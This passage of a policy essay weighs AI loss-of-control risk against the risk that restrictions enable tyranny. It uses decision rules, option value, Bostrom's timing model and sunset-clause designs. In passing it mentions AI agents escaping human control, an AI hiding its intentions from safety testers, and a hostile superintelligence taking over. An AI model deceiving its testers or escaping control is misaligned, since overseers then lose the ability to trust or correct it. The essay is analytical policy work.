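An example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and nobody knows which. A restriction would help a lot if alignment is hard and very little if it is easy, but it would make tyranny more likely in both cases.

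| | Control risk without restriction | Control risk with it | Tyranny risk without restriction | Tyranny risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | 40% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| **Alignment is easy** | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |

Each percentage point of control risk counts as one point of harm. Each percentage point of tyranny risk also counts as one if tyranny is as bad as losing control, or as five if it is five times as bad. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the restriction's other drawbacks and the small chance of both disasters happening.

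| | Harm without restriction | Harm with restriction | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equally bad, alignment hard** | 40 + 2 = 42 | 10 + 7 = 17 | Restriction, by 25 |
| **Equally bad, alignment easy** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.5 + 7 = 7.5 | No restriction, by 4.5 |
| **Tyranny five times as bad, alignment hard** | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 35 = 45 | Restriction, by 5 |
| **Tyranny five times as bad, alignment easy** | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0.5 + 35 = 35.5 | No restriction, by 24.5 |

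If tyranny and loss of control are equally bad, the expected-value choice depends on p, the chance that alignment is hard. The two options break even when p × 25 = (1 − p) × 4.5, which gives p = 4.5 ÷ 29.5, or about 15%. Expected value favors restricting AI when p is higher than that, so only people who are fairly confident that alignment is easy have a reason to object. The worst-case rule also favors restriction, because the worst figure is 42 without a restriction and 17 with one. The regret rule does too, because leaving AI unrestricted could turn out to be a mistake by 25 points, while restricting it could be a mistake by only 4.5.

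If tyranny is five times as bad, the rules no longer agree. The expected-value rule now favours restriction only if the probability that alignment is hard is above 24.5 ÷ 29.5, or about 83%, which is a higher threshold than before. The largest regret is now 24.5 with a restriction and 5 without one, so the regret rule switches to no restriction. The worst-case rule still favours restriction, because the worst loss is 45 with a restriction and 50 without one.

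These thresholds don't require an exact value of p. Someone who follows expected value and puts the chance of hard alignment anywhere between 20% and 80% should restrict in the first case and not in the second. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people can give a range but not a single figure, which he thinks is much more common than having no idea.

In this case, the worst-case and regret rules both assume a probability, though people often use them to avoid guessing one. Hard alignment is the worse possibility under either policy, so following the worst-case rule leads to the same choice as being certain that alignment is hard. With only two options and two possibilities, the regret rule always leads to the same choice as expected value with p set to 50%. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, and the same objection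 applies to the regret rule here.

Both rules still depend on other guesses, including the 40%, the 7% and how bad tyranny is. The regret rule stops favoring the restriction when tyranny is about 3 times as bad as losing control, and the worst-case rule stops favoring it at 6 times. Above 6, the restriction does more harm than good even if alignment is hard, so it is dominated and the choice of rule no longer matters.

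### Which possibilities go on the list

The example also leaves out the possibility that the restriction is much more dangerous than it looks. Suppose someone might capture the authority that enforces it, which would raise the risk of tyranny under the restriction to 40%. If the two disasters are again treated as equally bad and alignment is hard, the harm is 10 + 40 = 50 with a restriction and 42 without one, so the worst-case rule switches to no restriction. If alignment is easy, the harm is 40.5 with a restriction and 3 without. The largest regret from restricting is then 37.5, compared with 25 from not restricting, so the regret rule also switches to no restriction.

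These switches happen however unlikely capture is, once it is on the list. This is a serious weakness in the two rules that ignore probabilities, because an advocate on either side can get the result they want by adding one frightening possibility. Someone who follows expected value and thinks hard and easy alignment are equally likely would still restrict unless the chance of capture was above about 31%.

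Dominitz and Manski warn that a list that is too short treats an unproven belief as a fact, while one that is too long throws away credible information. Gardiner similarly thinks the worst-case rule should cover only realistic threats. That helps with threats that nearly everyone would dismiss, but it doesn't help much here, because much of the disagreement is about whether a captured AI agency or a rogue superintelligence is realistic. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls contradictory predictions that experts make from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Confident predictions about AI often fit this description. One remedy is for each side to write its list before seeing which policy the rule selects.

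People also need to agree on what "worst case" means. In the example, it means the higher of two levels of risk. If it instead means the worst thing that could conceivably happen, the worst-case rule can't choose between restricting and not restricting, because permanent mass suffering is possible either way.

### Precaution with a catastrophe on both sides

The precautionary principle is similar to the worst-case rule but looser. It is roughly the idea that people should avoid an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. Environmentalists at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin adopted a strong version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. This version appeals to people who fear AI because a company that wanted to build superintelligence would first have to prove it was safe, which no company can do.

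Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version is "literally paralyzing" because regulation also creates risks, so the principle forbids regulating, doing nothing, and everything in between. A worldwide AI authority might also cause serious harm, and its supporters can't prove that nobody will ever use it to set up a tyranny. If the principle required them to prove this, it would forbid the authority as firmly as it forbids superintelligence.

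Sunstein argues that people still find the principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. They also look at one problem at a time and overlook the solution's effects elsewhere. These habits are easy to find on both sides of the AI debate. Someone who has just read about the attack on Hugging Face can easily picture AI agents escaping human control, while someone who grew up under a secret police can easily picture the files an AI agency would keep.

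Sunstein still defends two narrower precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first is that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The second is that when they don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later (Step 7 covers what that ability is worth). Both principles fit loss of control well, but they also fit a lasting tyranny, so regulators who use them still need a way to compare the two risks.

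Sunstein's later work supplies part of a decision rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the worst-case rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in some conditions, including when nobody can put probabilities on a catastrophe. For that situation, his 2024 article builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when people can't estimate the odds, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and would find the worst outcome very hard to accept. AI fails the second condition, since people care a great deal about possible gains such as cures for diseases. Sunstein relaxes that condition by asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much people lose by avoiding the worse one.

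This version gives sensible results in the illustrative case. When the disasters are equally bad, a restriction reduces the worst case from 42 to 17 and makes the outcome only 4.5 points worse if alignment is easy, so precaution favours restriction. When tyranny is five times as bad, a restriction reduces the worst case by only 5 points, from 50 to 45, and makes the outcome 24.5 points worse if alignment is easy. The plain worst-case rule still favours restriction, but Sunstein's version gives little reason for it.

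In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for the worst-case rule, and that regulators who wait for exact numbers could act far too late. He accepts that regulation might do more harm than good, but the harm he has in mind is lost innovation, and he doesn't consider a catastrophe caused by the regulation itself. This omission matters little for the law he was defending, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on AI developers, but it would matter a lot for a treaty with inspectors and the right to bomb data centres.

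Sunstein ends his 2024 article by endorsing strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, and adds that if people take too many precautions, "so be it". That attitude is reasonable when excessive precaution wastes money, but much less so when it could lead to a permanent dictatorship. He also points out that a society that spent heavily to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability could soon have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely. Emergency powers pose a similar problem, because a government that took new ones for AI, then for engineered viruses, then for each later threat would end up with all of them at once.

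### Rights that no calculation may override

All three rules would rate a restriction enforced by inspecting chips and one enforced by torturing chip smugglers as equally good if both produced the same four probabilities. Most people would not, and a limit based on rights explains why. Such a limit also protects against bad arithmetic, because officials who are never allowed to jail their critics can't justify doing so with an inflated estimate of the chance of extinction.

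Much depends on how broad the right is. Tokson quotes two computer scientists, who write under the name AI Snake Oil, arguing that the state shouldn't restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people do reject the belief that AI could kill everyone, so this principle would rule out nearly any law aimed at that danger. Tokson replies that it would also invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He seems right, since governments regularly require people to buy insurance or stay out of dangerous buildings without waiting for everyone to agree about the risk.

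Narrower rights avoid this problem. Most licensing laws would not violate the right to a trial, to vote a government out or to criticise an AI agency without losing one's job. The MIRI draft would be harder to reconcile with these rights because its research ban covers teaching and publishing. Governments already limit the publication of nuclear research (Step 2), but that doesn't show that such limits are right.

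Rights can also count against leaving AI unregulated. People who never agreed to a 40% chance of losing control of their future could say that the companies creating that risk are violating their rights, much as a neighbour who stores dynamite in the cellar violates theirs before anything explodes. If so, both options violate rights, and the rule becomes as paralysing as the strong precautionary principle.

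It seems best to treat a short list of rights as absolute in practice, even for those who doubt that they are absolute in theory. The usual approach is to treat what a government does to people as worse than what it fails to prevent. That distinction is plausible when one person's death is at stake, but many people who believe in rights would allow an exception when everyone's life is at stake. Someone would then have to decide when the danger is great enough, and a would-be tyrant would want to make that decision. The rights to vote, speak and go to court belong on the list because people would use them to discover and undo a mistake about everything else.

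### Who gets to choose the rule

No decision rule is provably correct, so choosing one is partly a matter of values. So is judging whether tyranny is as bad as losing control or five times worse. In the illustrative case, those two choices largely determine the policy. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers who study threats to human survival makes such choices for everyone. Most of these researchers worked at a few elite universities or around San Francisco, often with money from billionaires.

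They show how values can slip into what looks like a technical definition. Bostrom's early work counts any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, people who lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, without much new technology, would have suffered a catastrophe in the same category as extinction. A permanent worldwide AI ban could also count as one, even if it oppressed nobody. Many people would be happy to live in such a world and might reasonably ask who decided it was a disaster.

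Cremer and Kemp also distrust expected value for risks like these. Made-up probabilities look scientific when multiplied, and a large enough number of future people can make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile to reduce a tiny risk. They suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, and having assemblies of ordinary citizens hear evidence and debate policies before the wider public approves them. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions than uniform ones, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

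It is hard to guess which option that caution would favor on AI, where both are frightening. Experiments that Sunstein describes offer a little evidence about the kind of rule people might choose. Asked to pick a way of sharing out goods, most people preferred the highest average so long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. They chose this over both the highest average alone and the best possible deal for the worst-off. Sunstein thinks people might sensibly treat risks the same way. For example, if the disasters were equally bad and the limit were 20 points of harm, the restriction would be acceptable at 17 points, but no restriction would be unacceptable at 42. If the limit were 5, both would be unacceptable, and people would have to find another policy or accept a higher limit.

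The main objection to consulting everyone is that it takes time, and companies would keep building more capable AI while the assemblies met. In practice, delay means choosing no new binding rules. The American government's guidance on regulation, which Sunstein quotes, lets agencies postpone a decision while they gather data but warns that postponing has costs too. With AI, governments may also lose the ability to act later, as Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, perhaps without realizing when they have lost it.

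But people also claim urgency to avoid debate. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of detention and surveillance, just 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their criticism also applies to AI companies, since a chief executive who decides to build superintelligence chooses a decision rule for everyone else without consulting them.

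A legislature could pass some measures quickly, without first agreeing on a decision rule. If a measure makes loss of control less likely and gives a would-be tyrant nothing useful, as a duty to report accidents might, it is worth adopting under all three calculations unless it has other serious drawbacks. The rules lead to different conclusions about powers that lower one risk by raising the other. Those powers most need slow public debate, even though they may be the ones governments most want in a hurry.

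## Step 7: Decide how long a restriction should last

A legislature that can't tell whether a restriction would do more good than harm could adopt it for a few years and then reconsider. This works only if people learn something useful in the meantime and can still end the restriction once they have. Waiting also does harm, because people die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and whoever enforces the restriction has more time to misuse that power.

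### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 explain why delaying a decision can be worthwhile. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* analyses the same kind of choice more generally. People who compare only the average results of building and not building will make the irreversible choice too often, because they overlook what they could learn by waiting. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

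The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. To use simpler numbers than the OECD's, suppose the farmland would be worth 100 and the forest is worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, depending on whether a rare plant in it turns out to be useful. On average the forest is worth 90, so a government that had to decide today would clear it. But if a survey will settle the question next year, the government can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 160 and clear it if it is worth 20. That gives an average of (160 + 100) ÷ 2 = 130, so waiting is worth 30, minus the value of the crops lost by starting a year late.

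In general, option value is the average payoff from making the best choice after learning more, minus the average payoff from the best choice made beforehand. It can't be negative, since a government that has waited can still do what it would have done anyway. But Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting. If the survey never happens, the government loses a year of crops and gains nothing.

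This condition is harder to meet for AI than for forests. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A botanist can study a forest without cutting it down, but people may have to build advanced AI to learn some of what they want to know about it. Belrose and Amodei both argued that alignment researchers need capable models to study. A restriction that kept such models from researchers would preserve the choice but waste much of the extra time. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem because people could keep studying existing models.

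It is also unclear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests where it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for deciding before they knew more came to over 75% of what the clean-up was worth to them. For AI, it would probably be a mistake to put much effort into calculating option value before settling how bad each disaster would be.

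### Two decisions that may be irreversible

People may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence, so option value seems to favour a restriction. But creating an authority strong enough to forbid superintelligence may also be irreversible, in which case option value favours waiting before creating one.

Environmental economists face the same problem in deciding when to regulate pollution. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that irreversible damage is a reason to act sooner and more strictly, while policy spending that can't be recovered is a reason to act later and do less. Sunstein likewise warns, in the summary of *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, that irreversible harms are "sometimes on all sides" of a problem.

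However, nobody has a plausible way to remove a hostile superintelligence, whereas legislatures have abolished many agencies. An AI authority becomes irreversible only if someone captures it and disables the means of abolishing it. A bad superintelligence could also take over much faster than a bad agency, leaving people less time to notice. These differences favour restricting first as long as the restriction starts with limited powers, but much less so if the authority would begin with files on most of the population and sole control of the best AI.

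A restriction meant to be temporary therefore counts as waiting only if someone can end it. Otherwise, the legislature has made one of the two irreversible choices without realizing it.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments could instead wait and restrict AI later if it starts to look more dangerous. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines whether they would still be able to. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a restriction harder or impossible and judges how reversible each would be.

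| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| **Almost impossible to reverse** | Cheaper training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less computing power; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can run and spread by itself |
| **Difficult to reverse** | AI chips in unknown hands; more widely scattered chip factories; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; power spread among more countries |
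| **Reversible** | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; refusal to admit inspectors; weak deterrence |

The most important change comes when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because a restriction then becomes much harder to enforce. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so inspectors can look for very large data centres, but running the finished model takes only a few, so they would have to look almost everywhere. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this, because training leaves many copies on different machines, and the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

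Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. AI already helps to build its successors (Step 1). If that help is substantial enough, which is open to argument, part of the window has already closed.

More efficient training has a similar effect. The computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. A limit on training compute would therefore be ten times too high after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

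There is no clear point of no return, because nobody can say how many smuggled chips would be too many or predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, with measures that he says cost relatively little and do not halt AI. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips do, require companies to report what their models can do, and open talks between the United States and China.

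This is a strong argument that waiting to act is risky. But the measures would also preserve a tyrant's options. Peter Barnett suggests chips that stop working unless they report their location, fewer direct sales to small buyers, and perhaps permanent inspectors at AI companies. Keeping chips in a few large data centres makes them easier to inspect, but also easier to seize. The company reports are the safest measure, since they would warn of danger without giving officials much control.

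The argument from invisible thresholds also applies to the regulating authority. Nobody can say how much monitoring would make that authority impossible to remove, so caution is a reason to keep its powers small as well as to restrict AI early.

### Past moratoria and the risk of a permanent one

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett) worries that a moratorium would not end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated "between a 10% and 50% chance" that society would impose an indefinite one. He counts a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions prevent the spread of advanced AI "for more than 10 years beyond the counterfactual under laissez-faire" and have "no fixed, predictable expiration date (without necessarily lasting forever)". He defines advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

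This is an estimate of the chance that society ends up with a long, open-ended restriction, whether or not it began as a short pause. People could easily misquote it as saying that up to half of all temporary pauses would become permanent. A restriction that delayed advanced AI by 15 years and then ended would count, provided nobody could have predicted when it would end.

The essay gives examples of past moratoria that ended quickly and others that became lasting bans. Scientists voluntarily stopped some research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in 1974 and soon resumed it. A 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also ended fairly quickly. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have no end in sight. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima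 accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

The DNA moratorium ended and the German one continued, probably in part because of who wanted to resume. The biologists had stopped their own work and had strong reasons to start again once they thought it was safe. In Germany, politicians made the decision, and many voters were happy for the reactors to stay shut. An AI moratorium could follow either pattern. The companies would push hard to restart, but people who feared for their jobs might want the ban to continue even after researchers had solved the safety problem.

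Matthew Barnett gives two more reasons to expect extensions. If the law requires companies to prove that a new system is safe, they may not manage it for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions from its testers. Ending a pause would also become more frightening the longer it lasted, since companies could suddenly use all the chips and ideas that had built up, so politicians might keep extending it. Development could also be held back without a formal ban. Building a nuclear plant is still legal in the United States, but nuclear power there has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

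None of these moratoria produced a tyranny, including the ones that never ended. Most people are probably glad that countries don't test nuclear weapons in the open air. So a pause can become permanent without becoming oppressive, and the essay needs a separate argument that permanence would lead to oppression.

Like Hanson's argument in Step 2, this one starts from falling costs. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban made chips eleven times as expensive, they might return to their old price in about a decade. Stopping better algorithms as well would mean policing what people publish. Countries that broke the ban could also become extremely rich. Matthew Barnett compares them to tax havens, which have survived many attempts to eliminate them. He concludes that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global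 police state, though he calls this uncertain. He adds that the effects of such a state could outlast it, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

Readers of the essay replied that countries would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. This seems right for most democracies, but if countries abandon the pause as soon as enforcement becomes oppressive, it will end whether or not AI is safe by then. Matthew Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not a far-fetched risk, since about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Those governments would accept oppressive enforcement much more readily than democracies would.

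Another reply was that a pause need not be indefinite to provide most of its benefit. Research could continue, and governments could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. On this view, it would be foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button because people might not need it. The essay takes no firm position on short pauses and describes their benefits and drawbacks as quite uncertain, so there is less disagreement here than the tone suggests.

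Part of the essay is also dated. Matthew Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thought that the evidence in 2023 was abstract and that GPT-4 already behaved about as ethically as an ordinary adult. The break-ins of July 2026 (Step 3) are more concrete evidence.

### Bostrom's timing model

People who favour strict controls often cite Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. But Bostrom (2026) has since argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that long delays are usually a mistake, at least for people already alive, because without superintelligence they will all die fairly soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

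The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

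**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people want to choose between now and never, so a more realistic version lets the launch wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of a disaster but costs the lives of people who die in the meantime. The best delay in years is

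**t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is how fast that risk falls, m₀ is people's yearly chance of dying now (1/40) and m₁ is their yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| How much of the remaining risk disappears each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
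|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| **50%** | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| **90%** | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

In this model, waiting a decade or more is usually worthwhile only when safety progress is steady but slow. If researchers make AI much safer every year, they finish the important work quickly and have little left to wait for. If they make almost no progress, people die during the wait and the launch is nearly as dangerous as before. So if alignment is nearly impossible, that is usually a reason against a very long pause rather than for one. The exception is when the starting risk is extremely high. At 99% with no progress, the best option in the model is never to launch.

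Other assumptions change the numbers but don't change this pattern much. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, they should wait longer, because distant centuries count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less.

Bostrom also thinks that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers would learn fastest in the first weeks and months after a system was ready for launch, because they could then test the system itself. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

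This is nearly the opposite of Peter Barnett's advice. Barnett thinks governments may never regain control after the point at which Bostrom would pause, because the dangerous model would already exist and nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Which of them is right depends on who has the model. A late pause might work if one careful company were well ahead and had good security. If several companies reached that point within months of each other, or if spies could steal the model, the pause could end before anyone had learned much.

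### How a pause could backfire

The timing model assumes that somebody can simply choose a launch date, which Bostrom says nobody can do in practice. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. Work could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI into the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of coups. Enforcement could require "a strong control apparatus" that moves the future in a more totalitarian direction. A short moratorium could also become permanent.

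Bostrom explains how that last failure could happen even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. People at the edge of a cold lake may sincerely intend to swim and still keep putting it off. Similarly, the officials in charge of launching superintelligence might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and so might their successors. Competition would normally prevent such repeated delays. They are more likely if a single international body has broad discretion over timing, which is roughly what the MIRI draft would create.

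These risks vary with the kind of pause. If the leading company uses up its lead to do safety work, the pause needs no inspectors and ends when a competitor catches up, but such leads are currently only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it increases the risk of militarisation and of a leader using AI to seize power. An international ban with no military exemptions could reduce both of those dangers, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

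Bostrom's list includes totalitarianism, but the equations leave it out. The 97% threshold is based only on lives lost to delay and to a failed launch. It omits the chance that a restriction leads to tyranny and the chance that someone uses a perfectly aligned superintelligence to rule everyone else. Including the first would shorten the best delay, while including the second would make a quick launch less attractive.

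### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most criticism of the paper concerns whose interests it counts. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that a philosopher who helped to found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously, should count only people alive today. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live in 2003 and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. The two answers don't contradict each other, but they show how little we can learn about AI itself from the 97% figure (Step 4 compares these views).

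Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Most people would find it absurd to be asked to accept a 95% chance of dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many of them also care about their grandchildren's grandchildren, whom the model leaves out. And the paper doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a total ban.

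Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this makes things worse, because readers will take away the message that speed is good, while Bostrom can answer every complaint by saying that it was only a calculation. Bostrom replied to similar complaints under the paper's forum version. He said that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often examine one part at a time. He added that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

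Häggström is right about the 97% figure, and nobody should use it to guide policy. A rule that permits a 95% chance of killing everyone leaves out most of what people value. But the finding about middling progress is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on counting only people alive today. Any steady yearly harm from waiting produces the same pattern, and a growing risk of tyranny is one such harm.

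### A model with a yearly risk of tyranny

A simple model shows how that works. It is only an approximation, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose launching advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk of losing control, and that each year under a restriction removes a fifth of whatever risk remains. Suppose also that each year of restriction adds a fixed chance of lasting tyranny, and that the two disasters are equally bad. Adding the two risks together gives the total:

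**Total risk after t years = 20% × 0.8ᵗ + (yearly tyranny risk × t)**

The first year of the restriction lowers AI risk by 4 points, from 20% to 16%. The second year lowers it by 3.2 points, the fifth by 1.6 and the tenth by 0.5. The restriction should end when another year would raise the risk of tyranny by more than it lowers AI risk.

| Tyranny risk added each year | Best length | AI risk left | Tyranny risk added in total | Total |
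|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | About 10 years | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| **2%** | About 3.5 years | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| **4% or more** | Do not start | 20% | 0% | 20% |

At 4%, even the first full year adds as much risk as it removes. (A pause of a few months would still help very slightly, because AI risk falls fastest at the beginning.)

The best length depends only weakly on the risk of tyranny. Halving the yearly risk adds only about three years, however small the risk already is. If the restriction added 0.3 percentage points to the risk of tyranny over a century, about enough to double 80,000 Hours' estimate, the best length would be about 33 years. By then the deaths from delayed medicine would matter far more than the risk of tyranny. Bostrom's formula, which includes those deaths but not the risk of tyranny, gives a best length of about three years for the same fall in AI risk.

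Doubling how bad tyranny would be has the same effect as doubling its probability. If tyranny is twice as bad as losing control, a yearly risk of 0.5% counts as 1%, and the best length for a restriction falls from about ten years to seven. If it is five times as bad, the best length is about two and a half years.

Slow safety research changes the answer more. With a yearly tyranny risk of 0.5%, the best length is about 5 years if safety research removes 50% of the remaining AI risk each year, 10 years if it removes 20%, and 14 years if it removes 5%. If it removes only 1%, the restriction isn't worth starting. Bostrom found the same pattern with deaths from old age in place of tyranny. A government that restricts AI but neglects safety research may therefore add to the risk of tyranny every year while doing little to reduce the risk from AI.

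The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the yearly risk stays constant. Setting up an authority may carry a risk of its own, however soon it closes. The yearly risk may also rise, as Hanson's argument in Step 2 suggests, because cheaper training would force inspectors to watch more and more people. If the risk began at 0.5% and rose by 0.25 percentage points every year, the best length would be about five years instead of ten. But a restriction that keeps anyone from using AI to seize power could lower the risk of tyranny each year. The only reasons to end it would then be the other drawbacks of waiting.

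### What happens if nobody stops in time

A restriction that lasts too long can be worse than none. If a restriction adds a 2% risk of tyranny each year, ending it after three and a half years leaves a total risk of about 16%, compared with 20% without any restriction. If it lasted 20 years, compounding the yearly risks would bring the total to about 33%. So if the chance of such an overrun is more than about one in four, it would be better not to start. A restriction that adds only 0.5% a year could run for 30 years, three times as long as it should, and still leave a total risk of about 14%.

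Matthew Barnett's worry matters most at this step. The more dangerous someone expects a restriction to be, the more carefully they have to consider both how long it should last and how likely it is to end on time.

The proposals say little about either question. As Step 1 noted, the Sanders–Casar pause would end when a new department was ready, whether or not AI was any safer, and the MIRI draft has no end date. With an expiry clause (Step 8), somebody would at least have to decide again whether to keep the restriction. They should then ask how much safer AI became during the past year and how many new powers the authority gained. If researchers learned little and the inspectors' powers grew a lot, another year would be hard to justify, even if AI were still very dangerous.

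## Step 8: Design the restriction so that it lowers both risks

The calculations so far use a fixed figure for the added risk of tyranny from restricting AI, but much of that risk depends on how legislators write the law. Two laws could set the same limit on training but differ greatly in who checks the chips, who can overrule the inspectors and when the inspectors' powers expire. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it creates less than the present course does.

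Most safeguards against abuse of a restriction also weaken control over AI, because they tend to make the power to restrict harder to use even for its intended purpose. A hearing that gives a wrongly accused researcher time to find a lawyer also gives a guilty one time to copy a model. Anyone choosing safeguards therefore needs to know how each would help keep the restriction from leading to tyranny, and what dangerous AI it might let through.

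### Powers that expire

In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman designed an "emergency constitution" because he feared that each new terrorist attack would lead to another permanent loss of liberty. A president could use special powers alone for a week or two after an attack. The legislature could then extend them for about two months by a simple majority. The next two months would take 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

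Requiring a larger majority for each renewal stops a temporary power from quietly becoming permanent. After about six months of Ackerman's scheme, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency by voting against renewal, so the government would need the consent of much of the opposition. With an expiry date, the power also ends if legislators do nothing. Under Sanders's March bill on data centres, by contrast, the moratorium would continue until Congress passed another law.

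The drawback is that the same 21 members could end a restriction while AI was still dangerous, and AI companies would know exactly how many votes they needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction has a 90% chance of being renewed each year if renewal takes a simple majority, and a 70% chance if it takes two-thirds. Its chance of surviving ten renewals is then about 35% under the simple-majority rule and 3% under the two-thirds rule. But a restriction that ought to last three and a half years, as in one of Step 7's examples, has to survive three renewals, and the two-thirds rule cuts the chance of that from 73% to 34%.

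It makes sense to require rising majorities only for the powers a tyrant would find most useful, such as searching homes for chips or barring researchers from publishing. Duties to test models and report accidents can stay in force under ordinary law. The limit on training could also expire in stages, which would reduce the rush that follows when a moratorium ends all at once.

None of this helps much where one party holds nearly every seat. Egypt's parliament, which the president's party dominated, kept renewing a state of emergency for almost thirty years after 1981.

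### Separate bodies to inspect, decide and punish

If one office inspects data centres, decides who broke the rules and sets the penalties, anyone who takes over that office controls the whole system. If three separate bodies do these jobs, they would have to take over all three. This separation also helps against AI companies, which sometimes try to capture the rules that govern them, as Lancieri (2025) points out in *AI regulation*.

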